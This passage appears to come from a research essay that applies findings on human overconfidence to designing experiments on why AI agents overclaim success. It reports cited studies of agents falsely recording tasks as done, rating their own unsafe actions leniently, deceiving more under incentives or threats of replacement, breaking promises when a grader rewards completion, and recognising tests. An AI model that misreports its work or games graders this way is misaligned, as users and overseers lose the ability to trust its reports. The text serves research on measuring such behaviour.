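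Another approach is to assign the stakes at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of participants read the same documents from a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver. One participant in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating a settlement, each privately predicted what a judge would award, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When participants learned their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900.

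Roles were assigned at random and everyone read the same documents, so prior beliefs and evidence cannot explain the larger gap. Participants who knew their role before reading could still have read with different questions in mind, and so noticed different facts. The order therefore matters when researchers test for a motive. If people learn what they stand to gain only after reading the evidence, the stakes cannot have changed what they noticed, though they might still affect which facts they recall.

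### Learning from one-sided feedback

Miller and Ross's first explanation assumes that people expect to succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, explained how experience can give people this expectation even when they have no skill. They wanted to account for the finding that both experts and non-experts often judged poorly but were very confident in their judgment.

Their explanation is that people often see the results of only one of the choices they make. An employer finds out how the people she hired perform, but not how the people she rejected would have performed. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 80 of them would do the job well. The manager has no ability to tell good applicants from bad ones, so her choices are as good as random:

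| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hired | 16 | 4 |
| 80 rejected | 64 | 16 |

The manager sees only the first row. Sixteen of her 20 hires do well, so she concludes that she is a good judge of people. To discover her mistake, she would have to know that 80% of the people she rejected would also have done well. Across both rows, she was right about only 32 of the 100 applicants.

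Her record would look good even if her judgment were worse than chance. If only 14 of her hires did well, she would still see more than twice as many successes as failures. Her success rate might also rise for reasons unrelated to her choices. If the company's training turned two of the four poor hires into good ones, 90% of her hires would do well.

Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined a selector's skill with the share of good applicants, the share the selector accepts, and the effect of being accepted. They reported in a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

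The review also describes a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. If better service earns better tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he has any insight. He could test this by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. But if his predictions are right, the experiment will cost him money. So people may know their feedback is one-sided and still have a reason not to correct it.

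Selectors rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done, but a medical school in Texas once did. *Belief in the unstructured interview* describes how a change in the law in 1979 forced the school to admit 50 applicants it had initially rejected largely because of their interviews. After medical training and a further year of practice, these students did not differ meaningfully from the others in academic performance, clinical performance, honours or drop-out rates. The training may have narrowed some initial differences, but the interviewers had evidently learned little that predicted who would become a good doctor.

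Users who discard whatever an AI agent reports as failed are in the manager's position.

### How people fill in the missing outcomes

The evidence is mixed on whether one-sided feedback makes people worse at decisions. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested how people learned to make decisions when they saw only a biased selection of outcomes. Their performance was no worse as a result. Participants reconstructed their experience using their general knowledge of the task, rather than simply remembering the outcomes they had seen.

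A person who gets no feedback about a rejected applicant may remember the applicant as having turned out to be unsuitable. Whether this helps depends on the person's skill. If a good recruiter rejects 80 applicants and 72 of them are unsuitable, assuming that all 80 were unsuitable will be right 90% of the time, and it will keep her from thinking that all applicants are as good as the ones she hires. But the unskilled manager in the example would be wrong about 64 of her 80 rejections, so she would remember making 96 correct decisions when she had made 32.

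Filling in the gaps can therefore correct one error while making another worse. In a later study, *Living and Learning*, Elwin (2013) used a recruitment task and proposed that people respond to the experiences they have had but cannot adjust for how those experiences were selected, even when their own decisions determined the selection. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, connect overoptimism with neglecting selection when people learn from others. For example, someone who studies only the projects that others chose to pursue will be too optimistic about projects in general.

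The economist Benjamin Enke found that moderately complex problems distract people from how their information was selected, and that a simple prompt to consider this corrects most of them. Showing them that more rational participants disagreed did not have this effect. This supports inattention over a motive as the explanation, since people who preferred a flattering conclusion would have less reason to abandon it when someone merely pointed out the missing data. Their mistake resembles overlooking what was not reported.

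But one-sided feedback does not always make people overrate themselves. Ghaffarzadegan's *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* models how a decision-maker sets a threshold, such as a college's admission standard, when feedback depends on the decision. The college can see when it has admitted a weak student but not when it has turned away a strong one. If it adjusts its standard only in response to the mistakes it can see, it will tend to become too strict.

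Missing feedback can also make people too modest. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* reports three experiments in which people consistently underestimated their performance on tasks without feedback, although they performed equally well with and without it. They rated their ability lower on those tasks and chose them less often. So hearing no bad news does not reliably make people confident, and researchers have to measure its effect in each setting.

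### Solutions that people didn't know they had missed

In almost any search, people lack evidence of what they missed. Deanna Caputo and David Dunning studied this problem in *What You Don't Know* (2005), using tasks with many possible solutions, such as finding words in a grid of letters. To judge how well they have done, people need to know how many words they found and how many they missed, but they can't count words they failed to notice.

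Finding 30 words in a grid is an excellent result if the grid contains 35 and a poor one if it contains 150, but the search may feel much the same either way. Caputo and Dunning found that people's ratings of their own performance depended on how many solutions they had found and had little relation to how many they had missed.

They then showed participants the missed solutions. The participants lowered their self-ratings and judged their performance more accurately. If they had mainly been protecting their self-esteem, they could have dismissed the missed words as obscure or unfair. The lower ratings suggest that ignorance had caused much of the original error. They don't rule out a motive, because the missed solutions may have been harder to explain away than a vaguer sign of failure.

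A code reviewer has the same difficulty as Caputo and Dunning's participants, because it can count the bugs it reports but not the ones it overlooks. The agents that claimed to have read everything in the file reviews were in a different position, because they could have listed the unopened files from their own records.

### When rational people look overconfident as a group

Surveys often find that most people consider themselves better than most others. In a well-known survey by Ola Svenson (1981), 93% of the American students rated themselves as more skilful drivers than the median driver in their group. At most half of them could have been right. (The median matters here. As Moore and Healy point out, most people can be above the average if a few are far below it, but not above the median.)

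Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that such a result does not prove that anyone is irrational. In an example from their paper with Moore, 60% of drivers could reasonably think themselves better than average. Benoît and Dubra worked out in the 2011 paper how large that share can be.

Suppose people place themselves in the top fifth only if they think they have at least a 50% chance of belonging there, and suppose their beliefs are calibrated. Then at least half of the people who place themselves in the top fifth must be in it. The top fifth contains 20% of the group, so no more than 40% can place themselves there, and a higher share would show overconfidence. For the top half, the same calculation gives a limit of 100%. Almost everyone can therefore rationally claim to be better than the median, provided many of them think it only slightly more likely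 than not, so Svenson's 93% cannot show overconfidence by itself.

The same reasoning gives a useful test for agents' reports. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds, and suppose it says "done" only when its confidence is at least *t*. If it is calibrated, at least a share t of its "done" reports must be true. The share of tasks on which it says "done" therefore cannot exceed:

p / t

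With a threshold of 50%, an agent can say "done" on at most twice as many tasks as it completes. The example agent, which succeeded on 70% of its tasks and reported success on 87%, passes easily. The agents in Advani's personal-app tasks exceeded the limit. In the two designs that sometimes recorded "fail", they succeeded on 24% of the tasks, so the limit was 48%, but they recorded "success" on 82%.

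Only 29% of those "success" entries were true. Calibrated agents could have produced that result only by recording "success" when they thought the task had probably failed. More likely, many of the agents were too confident, though the test cannot show why.

### What carries over to AI agents

Tetlock and Levi's argument applies to agents, because both explanations of overclaiming are flexible too. If an agent claims success despite an error message, someone who thinks overclaiming is an innocent error can say that the agent misunderstood the message. If an agent admits a failure, someone who thinks overclaiming has a motive can say that the agent expected the user to find out. Researchers can avoid this stalemate only by stating in advance what each explanation predicts, including how much the agent should be able to notice.

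The timing in Miller's experiment and in the lawsuit study is also worth copying. An agent that learns before starting that failure will have serious consequences may plan differently, run different tests and so collect different evidence. If it learns this only after finishing the work, the stakes can't have affected its record up to that point. Even then, researchers have to word the message carefully, since telling an agent that a task was important might also suggest that it was difficult.

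Researchers can adapt Caputo and Dunning's method by showing an agent what it missed and asking it to assess its work again. An agent that overclaimed only out of ignorance should lower its assessment. One that still claims success either did not understand the new evidence or has some other reason for its claim, so the test is more informative if the evidence is easy to understand. As a control, researchers should also show agents evidence that confirms their successes.

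The findings about people transfer to AI agents much less well than the methods do. Miller and Ross were explaining the behavior of people who had spent their lives pursuing goals and seeing some of the results, and their opponents explained it by self-esteem and reputation. A language model has a different history and may have nothing that corresponds to self-esteem. It has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people explaining their own successes and failures. When the agents that Greenblatt observed blamed their failures on things outside their control, they may have been reproducing the way people write about failure, whatever caused people to write that way.

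## How an experiment can equalize what the agent could know

An experiment that changes the stakes while holding the evidence fixed could answer Tetlock and Levi, and it is easier to run on AI agents than on people. Researchers can save an agent's record when it finishes its work, copy it, and change the stakes by adding a different sentence to each copy before the agent writes its report. Every copy then contains the same work and results.

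### Setting up the evidence

Suppose the tasks are bug fixes. The researchers pause each attempt after the agent's last edit and run hidden tests to check whether the fix works. The agent never sees the results, and its report can't affect how the researchers classify the attempt. They then keep equal numbers of successes and failures, which gives the agent as many chances to underclaim as to overclaim.

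Failed attempts tend to come from harder tasks. For some kinds of work, researchers can avoid this by deciding the outcome at random. For example, an agent might submit changes to a database through software that randomly stores half of them and discards the rest. Nothing the agent did would then distinguish the successes from the failures.

Before writing its report, the agent receives a test result that is equally reliable for successes and failures. If the test is right 90% of the time, it returns "fail" for 90% of failures and "pass" for 90% of successes. In the probability model, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so 1 − d equals f. The test must sometimes fail correct work, because otherwise an agent that followed it could err only by overclaiming.

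The test should run automatically so that the agent can't skip it. (Researchers can study separately whether agents avoid bad news by making a check optional.) The researchers also tell the agent that half of the attempts failed and that the test is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the agent should put the probability of success at 90% after a "pass" and 10% after a "fail".

Next, the researchers confirm that the result entered the agent's record. A log showing that the test ran doesn't prove this, since the surrounding program may shorten a long output before the model reads it. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, they counted an agent as having read a defect only if every line needed to identify it appeared in output that the model could see. Researchers can check for test results by putting a unique code in each one and searching for it in the text sent to the model.

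The agent also needs an honest way to respond. If it can finish a task only by recording "success", the experiment can't show whether it would have admitted a failure. For *DecepEval*, a benchmark of deception by agents, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked that every task allowed a course of action consistent with the evidence, and discarded tasks they couldn't repair.

### Changing one thing at a time

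With the records saved, the researchers can vary three things separately:

| What changes | In one copy | In another copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The test is right 90% of the time | The test is right 60% of the time |
| What the checker can see | Someone will compare the report with the hidden tests | Someone will read only the report |
| What the agent gains | Reports of success earn a high score | Accurate reports earn a high score |

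In ordinary work, when someone else can see the outcome, the agent can often learn it from them. The customers in Advani's telecom tasks, for example, could see the outcome and tell the agent about it. In the experiment, the checker may know the outcome but sends nothing back to the agent.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes a minimal model of an agent that cares only about payment, which gives a prediction for the second row of the table. The agent's claim matches the outcome if someone verifies it. If nobody does, any bonus for success makes it optimal to claim success regardless of what happened. Given 200 successes, 200 failures and the 90% test, this agent would make about 20 overclaims and 20 underclaims if it expected verification, and 200 overclaims and no underclaims if it didn't. An agent that claims success out of habit would make the same errors in both cases.

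As in Miller's experiment, the agent should learn the stakes only after finishing the work, so that the copies still match.

### Leaving room for doubt

An agent that can only say "done" or "failed" has to guess when it is unsure. Researchers should therefore let it say "I could not verify this", and count these reports separately for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

Researchers should offer this option in the same words in every copy, because wording can matter more than stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave trivia questions to 12 versions of small open models and told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place,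 raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. If researchers named the option in one copy and not in another, the difference in wording could hide any effect of a motive.

The researchers should also ask for a probability of success, preferably from a separate copy of the agent so that the number doesn't influence the report. If the agent gives 10% in one copy and writes "done" in the other, it has understood the test but set a very low threshold for claiming success. If it gives 70%, it has underrated the evidence. Across equal numbers of successes and failures, a calibrated agent's probabilities should average 50%, so an average above or below that can reveal a bias even when the yes-or-no reports do not.

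### Four hundred runs

Suppose the researchers collect 200 successes and 200 failures. The test, which is right 90% of the time, gives these results:

| | Test returns "pass" | Test returns "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 successes | 180 | 20 |
| 200 failures | 20 | 180 |

An agent that reports whatever the test shows would make about 20 overclaims and 20 underclaims. Suppose the real agent makes 50 overclaims and 8 underclaims. It then misreports 25% of its failures and 4% of its successes, a difference of 21 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the test can't explain it because it was equally reliable for failures and successes.

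The counts also show that the agent used more than the test. If it accepted every "pass", it overrode 30 of the 180 correct "fail" results and 12 of the 20 false alarms. An agent that ignored "fail" results at random would have overridden the same share of each. This agent overrode a much larger share of the false alarms, so it must have learned something from the work itself. That other evidence may not be equally clear for successes and failures, which could explain the lean toward claiming success.

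A *matched reader* helps to answer this. It is a second model or person that did not do the work and judges its outcome from the same record. Here are two possible results:

| | Overclaims | Underclaims | Difference between the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 50 | 8 | 21 points |
| A reader with a similar lean | 45 | 9 | 18 points |
| A reader with almost no lean | 21 | 19 | 1 point |

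(For a reader, an "overclaim" is a judgment that a failed attempt succeeded, and an "underclaim" is the reverse.)

If the reader makes 45 and 9 errors, most of the lean comes from how such records are read. The reader has no failure of its own to hide, yet its lean is 18 points compared with the agent's 21, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the reader makes 21 and 19 errors, reading the record doesn't produce a lean towards success, so the agent's lean is tied to having done the work. That could mean the agent has a motive to defend its work, or that doing the work changes how a model interprets the result.

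### Choosing the reader

The reader should normally be the same model as the agent, but in a new conversation, because models differ greatly in how readily they approve work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 94.8% of the wrong work and rejected 1.6% of the correct work, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% and rejected 58.4%. Neither separated right from wrong much better than chance. If Opus did the work and Astra read the record, the comparison would show a large difference even if having done the work had no effect.

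The same problem limits what researchers can conclude from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). In that study, models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. The models may have been defending their own work, or they may have preferred the kind of answer they tend to write. A fresh copy of the same model would have the same preferences but would not have written the answer in its current conversation.

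The reader must also have the same evidence as the original agent. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent could run programs while reviewing them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, the opposite of the usual lean toward acceptance. According to its logs, it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A reader who could do the same would be judging evidence that the original agent never had.

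Instructions matter for the same reason. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study leaned toward success, much like the reader who makes 45 and 9 errors. With ordinary instructions, they gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of success, and that share fell to 45% when they were told to look for bugs. A reader told to find faults would therefore lean less toward success than an agent told to write a report, even if both judged evidence the same way.

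### Models rating their own actions

In March 2026, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, reported a test of whether having done the work changes a model's judgment. A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. The researchers asked for ratings of the same action in different positions:

| Format | Where the action appeared |
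|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user's message, in a new conversation |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier turn, after which the user asked for a rating |
| Same turn | In the same response as the rating |

The experiment also varied whether the model rating an action had produced it. It tested ten models on tasks that included judging whether code was correct, whether code was secure, and whether an action on a computer was risky.

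In the correctness experiment, models wrote fixes for real software bugs, and the projects' tests showed which fixes worked. The baseline ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell to 0.92 when the fix was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Models raised their ratings of broken fixes more than those of working ones, so they would overclaim more if they based their reports on the same judgments.

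Models sometimes judged an action to be much safer when they treated it as their own. The researchers planted comments in code that tricked models into writing insecure fixes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when it treated the fix as its own. In a simulated email account, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Reversals in which a model judged its own action to be riskier were five to ten times less common.

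The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just generated. When a model rated another model's fixes in the previous-turn and same-turn formats, the score stayed at 0.99, so the formats did not make models lenient in general. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Average ratings of insecure code typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale when the stated author changed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a clearer effect with other material. All ten judges scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. A matched reader should therefore receive the record without a label saying who wrote it.

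The bias fits the result in which the agent makes 50 and 8 errors and the reader makes 21 and 19, but even this need not show a motive. Khullar and colleagues changed who had produced the action, not what the model stood to gain from a good rating. They suggest that generating an action acts as a commitment that influences the later judgment, and they think it very unlikely that the models were scheming.

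This could happen because a language model continues the text in front of it, and people who have just presented a solution usually go on to describe it favourably. A model that misread the bug when it wrote the fix may also keep that misreading when it rates the fix in the same conversation, whereas a new conversation prompts it to interpret the bug again.

If the model had a drive to make its own work look good, it would also have had a reason to rate the code higher when told that it wrote it. Telling models this had only a small effect, which is evidence against such a drive, though the models may not have believed what they were told. When Khullar and colleagues presented essays from elsewhere as a model's own, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly on average than unattributed essays.

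Their tests were simpler than most agents' work, with few turns and no long transcripts. The 400-run experiment would show whether the same bias affects reports at the end of a long task.

### Causes that survive equal evidence

Even with a balanced test, an agent can lean towards claiming success for at least four reasons that don't involve a motive:

| Cause | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|
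| A learned habit of writing "done" | The agent's report and its stated probability, from copies of the same record |
| Experience of a high success rate | The agent's confidence just before and just after the test result |
| Trust in other tool output | Records with and without messages such as "saved successfully" |
| Lost context | A test result that appears early in the record and one repeated just before the report |

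A habit can persist even when it lowers the model's score. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer questions or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the prompt. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty.

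The models often had the information to do better. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10 points, Gemini 3 Flash's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.52. It would have been −0.17 if the model had answered only when its own stated confidence justified the risk. An agent with a similar habit of writing "done" would overclaim whether or not it benefited from doing so. Comparing its report with its separately stated probability of success would reveal the habit, because the agent would claim success even when it considered success unlikely.

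A high prior success rate works differently, because it changes what the agent believes. If an agent is used to succeeding on 90% of its tasks, a "fail" from the 90% accurate test lowers its confidence only to 50%. At a prior of 95%, the agent is still 68% confident after a "fail". If it reports success whenever its confidence exceeds 50%, it says "done" in all 400 runs, making 200 overclaims and no underclaims.

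Telling the agent that half of the attempts failed should prevent overconfidence, but the agent may not apply that fact to its own work. Before starting, the Gemini agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study estimated their chance of success at 99% on average. An agent that kept this expectation would still be 92% confident that it had succeeded after a test returned "fail". Researchers could detect this problem by asking for the agent's confidence just before the test. They could also tell different copies of the agent different success rates and check whether the copies' reports change to match.

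Trust in tools can't bias an agent toward claiming success if the agent's only evidence is the balanced test. But the record usually contains other results that look like success, such as a passing test that the agent wrote itself. *FeatureArc* (2026), a study of agents that add features to software in stages, found that 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the agents' own tests failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden ones.

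The agents usually dismissed a failing result at the end of a stage. They had first run the same test on the starting code, to see whether it already failed there, in only 23 of 321 cases. Since their tests were so uninformative, ignoring a failure was not always a bad guess. But an agent that accepts every "pass" and explains away every "fail" will overclaim even when passes and fails are equally reliable. Removing the agent's own test results from one copy of the record would show how much they had outweighed the balanced test.

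Lost context is the hardest cause to rule out on long tasks. The surrounding program may replace early parts of the record with a summary, and even if the full text remains, the model may fail to connect an early result with the final report. Under neutral instructions, Xu and colleagues classified Claude Opus 5's behaviour as deceptive in 9% of tasks about reporting tool results and 58% of long tasks with changing facts. Lost context could explain part of this difference, although the tasks differed in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 2.2% and 1.5%, so lost context doesn't affect every model equally. If repeating the test result just before the report removed most of the overclaims, the agent had probably lost track of the result.

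### A lean that follows the payoff

None of these four causes depends on what the agent stands to gain. The strongest sign of a motive is therefore a lean that changes with the payoff while the evidence stays fixed. Suppose the researchers run three copies of the 400 records with different scoring rules:

| What earns a high score | Overclaims | Underclaims | Difference between the two error rates |
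|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of success | 50 | 8 | 21 points |
| Accurate reports | 30 | 15 | 7.5 points |
| Reports of failure | 14 | 38 | −12 points |

Here the payoff explains 13.5 of the 21 points in the first row. The other 7.5 points remain when accuracy is rewarded, so they need another explanation. An agent that simply had a habit of writing "done" would make about 50 and 8 errors under every rule.

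The last row matters because a shift in one direction can have other causes. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, changing only one sentence about the consequences for the model that had written them. The judges became more lenient when told that low scores would get that model retrained or shut down. They were also mostly more lenient when told that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users, although the researchers had expected them to be stricter. On subtly harmful responses, one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

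The judges themselves gained nothing, and opposite consequences shifted their verdicts in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training had taught the judges to avoid conflict rather than reason about consequences. One judge wrote 4,560 explanations and mentioned the consequences in none of them, so researchers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why its verdict changed.

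Xu and colleagues' benchmark provides the broadest evidence that stakes affect agents' reports. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair gave the agent the same facts, tools and injected failures, but one was neutral and the other added pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to deceive, or a conflict between goals. In one opportunity task, for example, the system checked only whether the attachments were complete and accepted the agent's account of its review.

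Across nine models and three kinds of task, the added condition raised the rate of deceptive behaviour by 41.6 percentage points on average. In the tool-use tasks, the average rate rose from about 10% to 51%. Incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models in these tasks. Both versions showed explicit error messages when tools failed, so missing evidence can't explain the increase.

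Xu and colleagues counted deception but not underclaims, so their results don't show how the balance between overclaims and underclaims changed. The added sentence may also have told the agent what someone wanted it to write. In one conflict task, a department required the agent to preserve its original conclusion, and an agent that did so may just have been following instructions. A payoff test has to separate what earns a reward from what the user wants.

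In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) equalized what a model could know by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and internal memos. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The contrast between grader and leadership matters because a model that learns only what graders reward may reasonably assume that everyone else wants it too.

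Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training:

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
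| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The task and its facts were the same, so the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded. Its rate of broken promises fell sharply when it learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty, but stayed close to its earlier level when it learned that the grader rewarded completion. Apparently it had already been acting as if completion was rewarded.

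Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap on a task that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, which is closer to a false report of success than a broken promise is. The same method would suit the 400 runs. One copy of the agent would learn that graders reward confident claims and users want candour, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy overclaimed much more, obedience to users could not explain the difference.

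If the lean stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores numbers in a prompt may still have a motive from training. The models in Wang and colleagues' study barely reacted to a 100-point penalty. Some of Moon's models ignored a stated threshold even when told the probability that their answer was right. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it, those models averaged 0.037.

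Researchers need to show that the payoff can affect the agent's behavior. Højmark and colleagues did this with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. If the agent adopts the style it believes the grader prefers but its success reports don't change, its tendency to overclaim success is less likely to depend on the payoff.

The effect of a reward may also depend on how clear the evidence is. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) used unequal payoffs to study motivated reasoning in people. The payoffs affected people who adopted the best-fitting explanation more than people who weighed the explanations as Bayesians. A reward might similarly influence which of two plausible readings of a record an agent chooses, without making it deny a clear failure. Repeating the payoff comparison with the 60% test would make such an effect more likely to appear.

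### If the agent recognizes the test

An agent that realizes it is in an experiment may report more honestly than it would to a real user. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could tell evaluations from real use well above chance. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

Making temptation more obvious can reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues combined four inducements instead of using one, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its explicit refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. An experimenter who combined several incentives might wrongly conclude that the agent had no motive to mislead.

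The best remedy is to start from real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. The new model suspected it was being tested about as often as models did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a related method that replays an agent's real work and adds the evaluation question at the end.

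To study success reports, researchers could take records of an agent's real work, cut them off before the final message and have the agent write that message again. The records should come from the same model. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found largely disappeared when models judged another model's code, so replaying another agent's work could hide the effect under study.

Williams and colleagues found that simulations were least accurate where they failed to reproduce the real environment. They predicted that one kind of cheating would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 responses, but it occurred 35.2 times. Rewriting only the final report reduces this problem because the agent has already finished using its tools.

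Suspicion of being tested is most damaging when it differs between the copies. A prompt with a sentence about rewards may look like a trap, while the neutral version looks ordinary. Researchers can ask further copies how likely they think it is that they are being tested. They can also keep the suspicious sentence out of the prompt by teaching the agent about payoffs through training documents, as Højmark and colleagues did.

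### If equal signals are not equally noticed

A test can be equally reliable for successes and failures while its "fail" results are harder to notice than its "pass" results. "Fail" might appear in the middle of a long log, while "pass" gets its own line. Suppose the agent notices every "pass" but misses a fifth of the "fail" results, and reports success unless it notices a failure. It will miss 36 of the 180 correct "fail" results and receive a false "pass" on another 20 failures, making 56 overclaims. It will also miss 4 of the 20 "fail" results that were wrongly given to successes, leaving 16 underclaims. The two error rates differ by 20 points, almost as much as in the original example, even though the agent has no motive to overclaim.

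The two results should therefore have the same length, format and position. Even then, the word "fail" might trigger a habit of explaining errors away. Researchers could replace the words with two neutral codes, tell the agent what each code means, and swap the meanings in half of the runs.

After the agent has written its report, researchers could ask it to repeat the test result. If it recalls 98% of the passes but only 80% of the failures, it didn't notice the two equally. An agent that was hiding a failure might also pretend to have forgotten it, so the researchers should ask the matched reader the same question. Probing the agent's internal states could also help. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that agents' internal states predicted success better than their outputs in all nine settings it tested.

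The payoff comparison is less vulnerable to this problem. The agent reads the test result in the same form under every scoring rule, so a fixed tendency to miss failures can't explain why the lean changes with the rule. To keep the rule from affecting how the agent reads the result, the researchers should state the rule only after showing the result.

### If training built the motive into inattention

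An agent might fail to notice its failures because training rewarded it for not noticing them. If graders reward confident reports, a model that overlooks signs of failure will write such reports more easily than one that notices them. Training could therefore reinforce overlooking them. The errors would then count as motivated, even though the agent would sincerely believe its reports.

The 400-run experiment could miss this. A matched reader running on the same model might have the same blind spot and make 45 and 9 errors. A new scoring rule that left the agent free to admit the failure might change nothing, because the agent wouldn't have noticed it. The honesty instruction in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since its effect suggests that agents hadn't noticed the truncated data but doesn't show why they hadn't.

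To find out whether training rewards cause a model to overlook failures, researchers have to vary the training. They could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for how successful its final report sounds and the other for the actual outcome and the report's accuracy. Both models would then judge the same 400 saved records. If the model rewarded for sounding successful overlooked more "fail" results, its training rewards would have caused the inattention.

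The experiment could also test how specific the inattention was by adding notices to the records that have no bearing on success, such as a change to a file's name, in the same format as the test results. A model that had become careless in general would miss both kinds of message more often, while one that had learned to overlook failure would miss mainly the "fail" results.

Outside researchers usually can't retrain a leading model, but developers can compare versions saved during training. Højmark and colleagues compared four such versions of o3 and found that later ones were generally more sensitive to the grader's preferences, while sensitivity to other conflicts of preference changed comparatively little. Later versions also differ in ability, so a similar trend in overlooked failures would be weaker evidence than a difference between two copies of a model trained with different graders.
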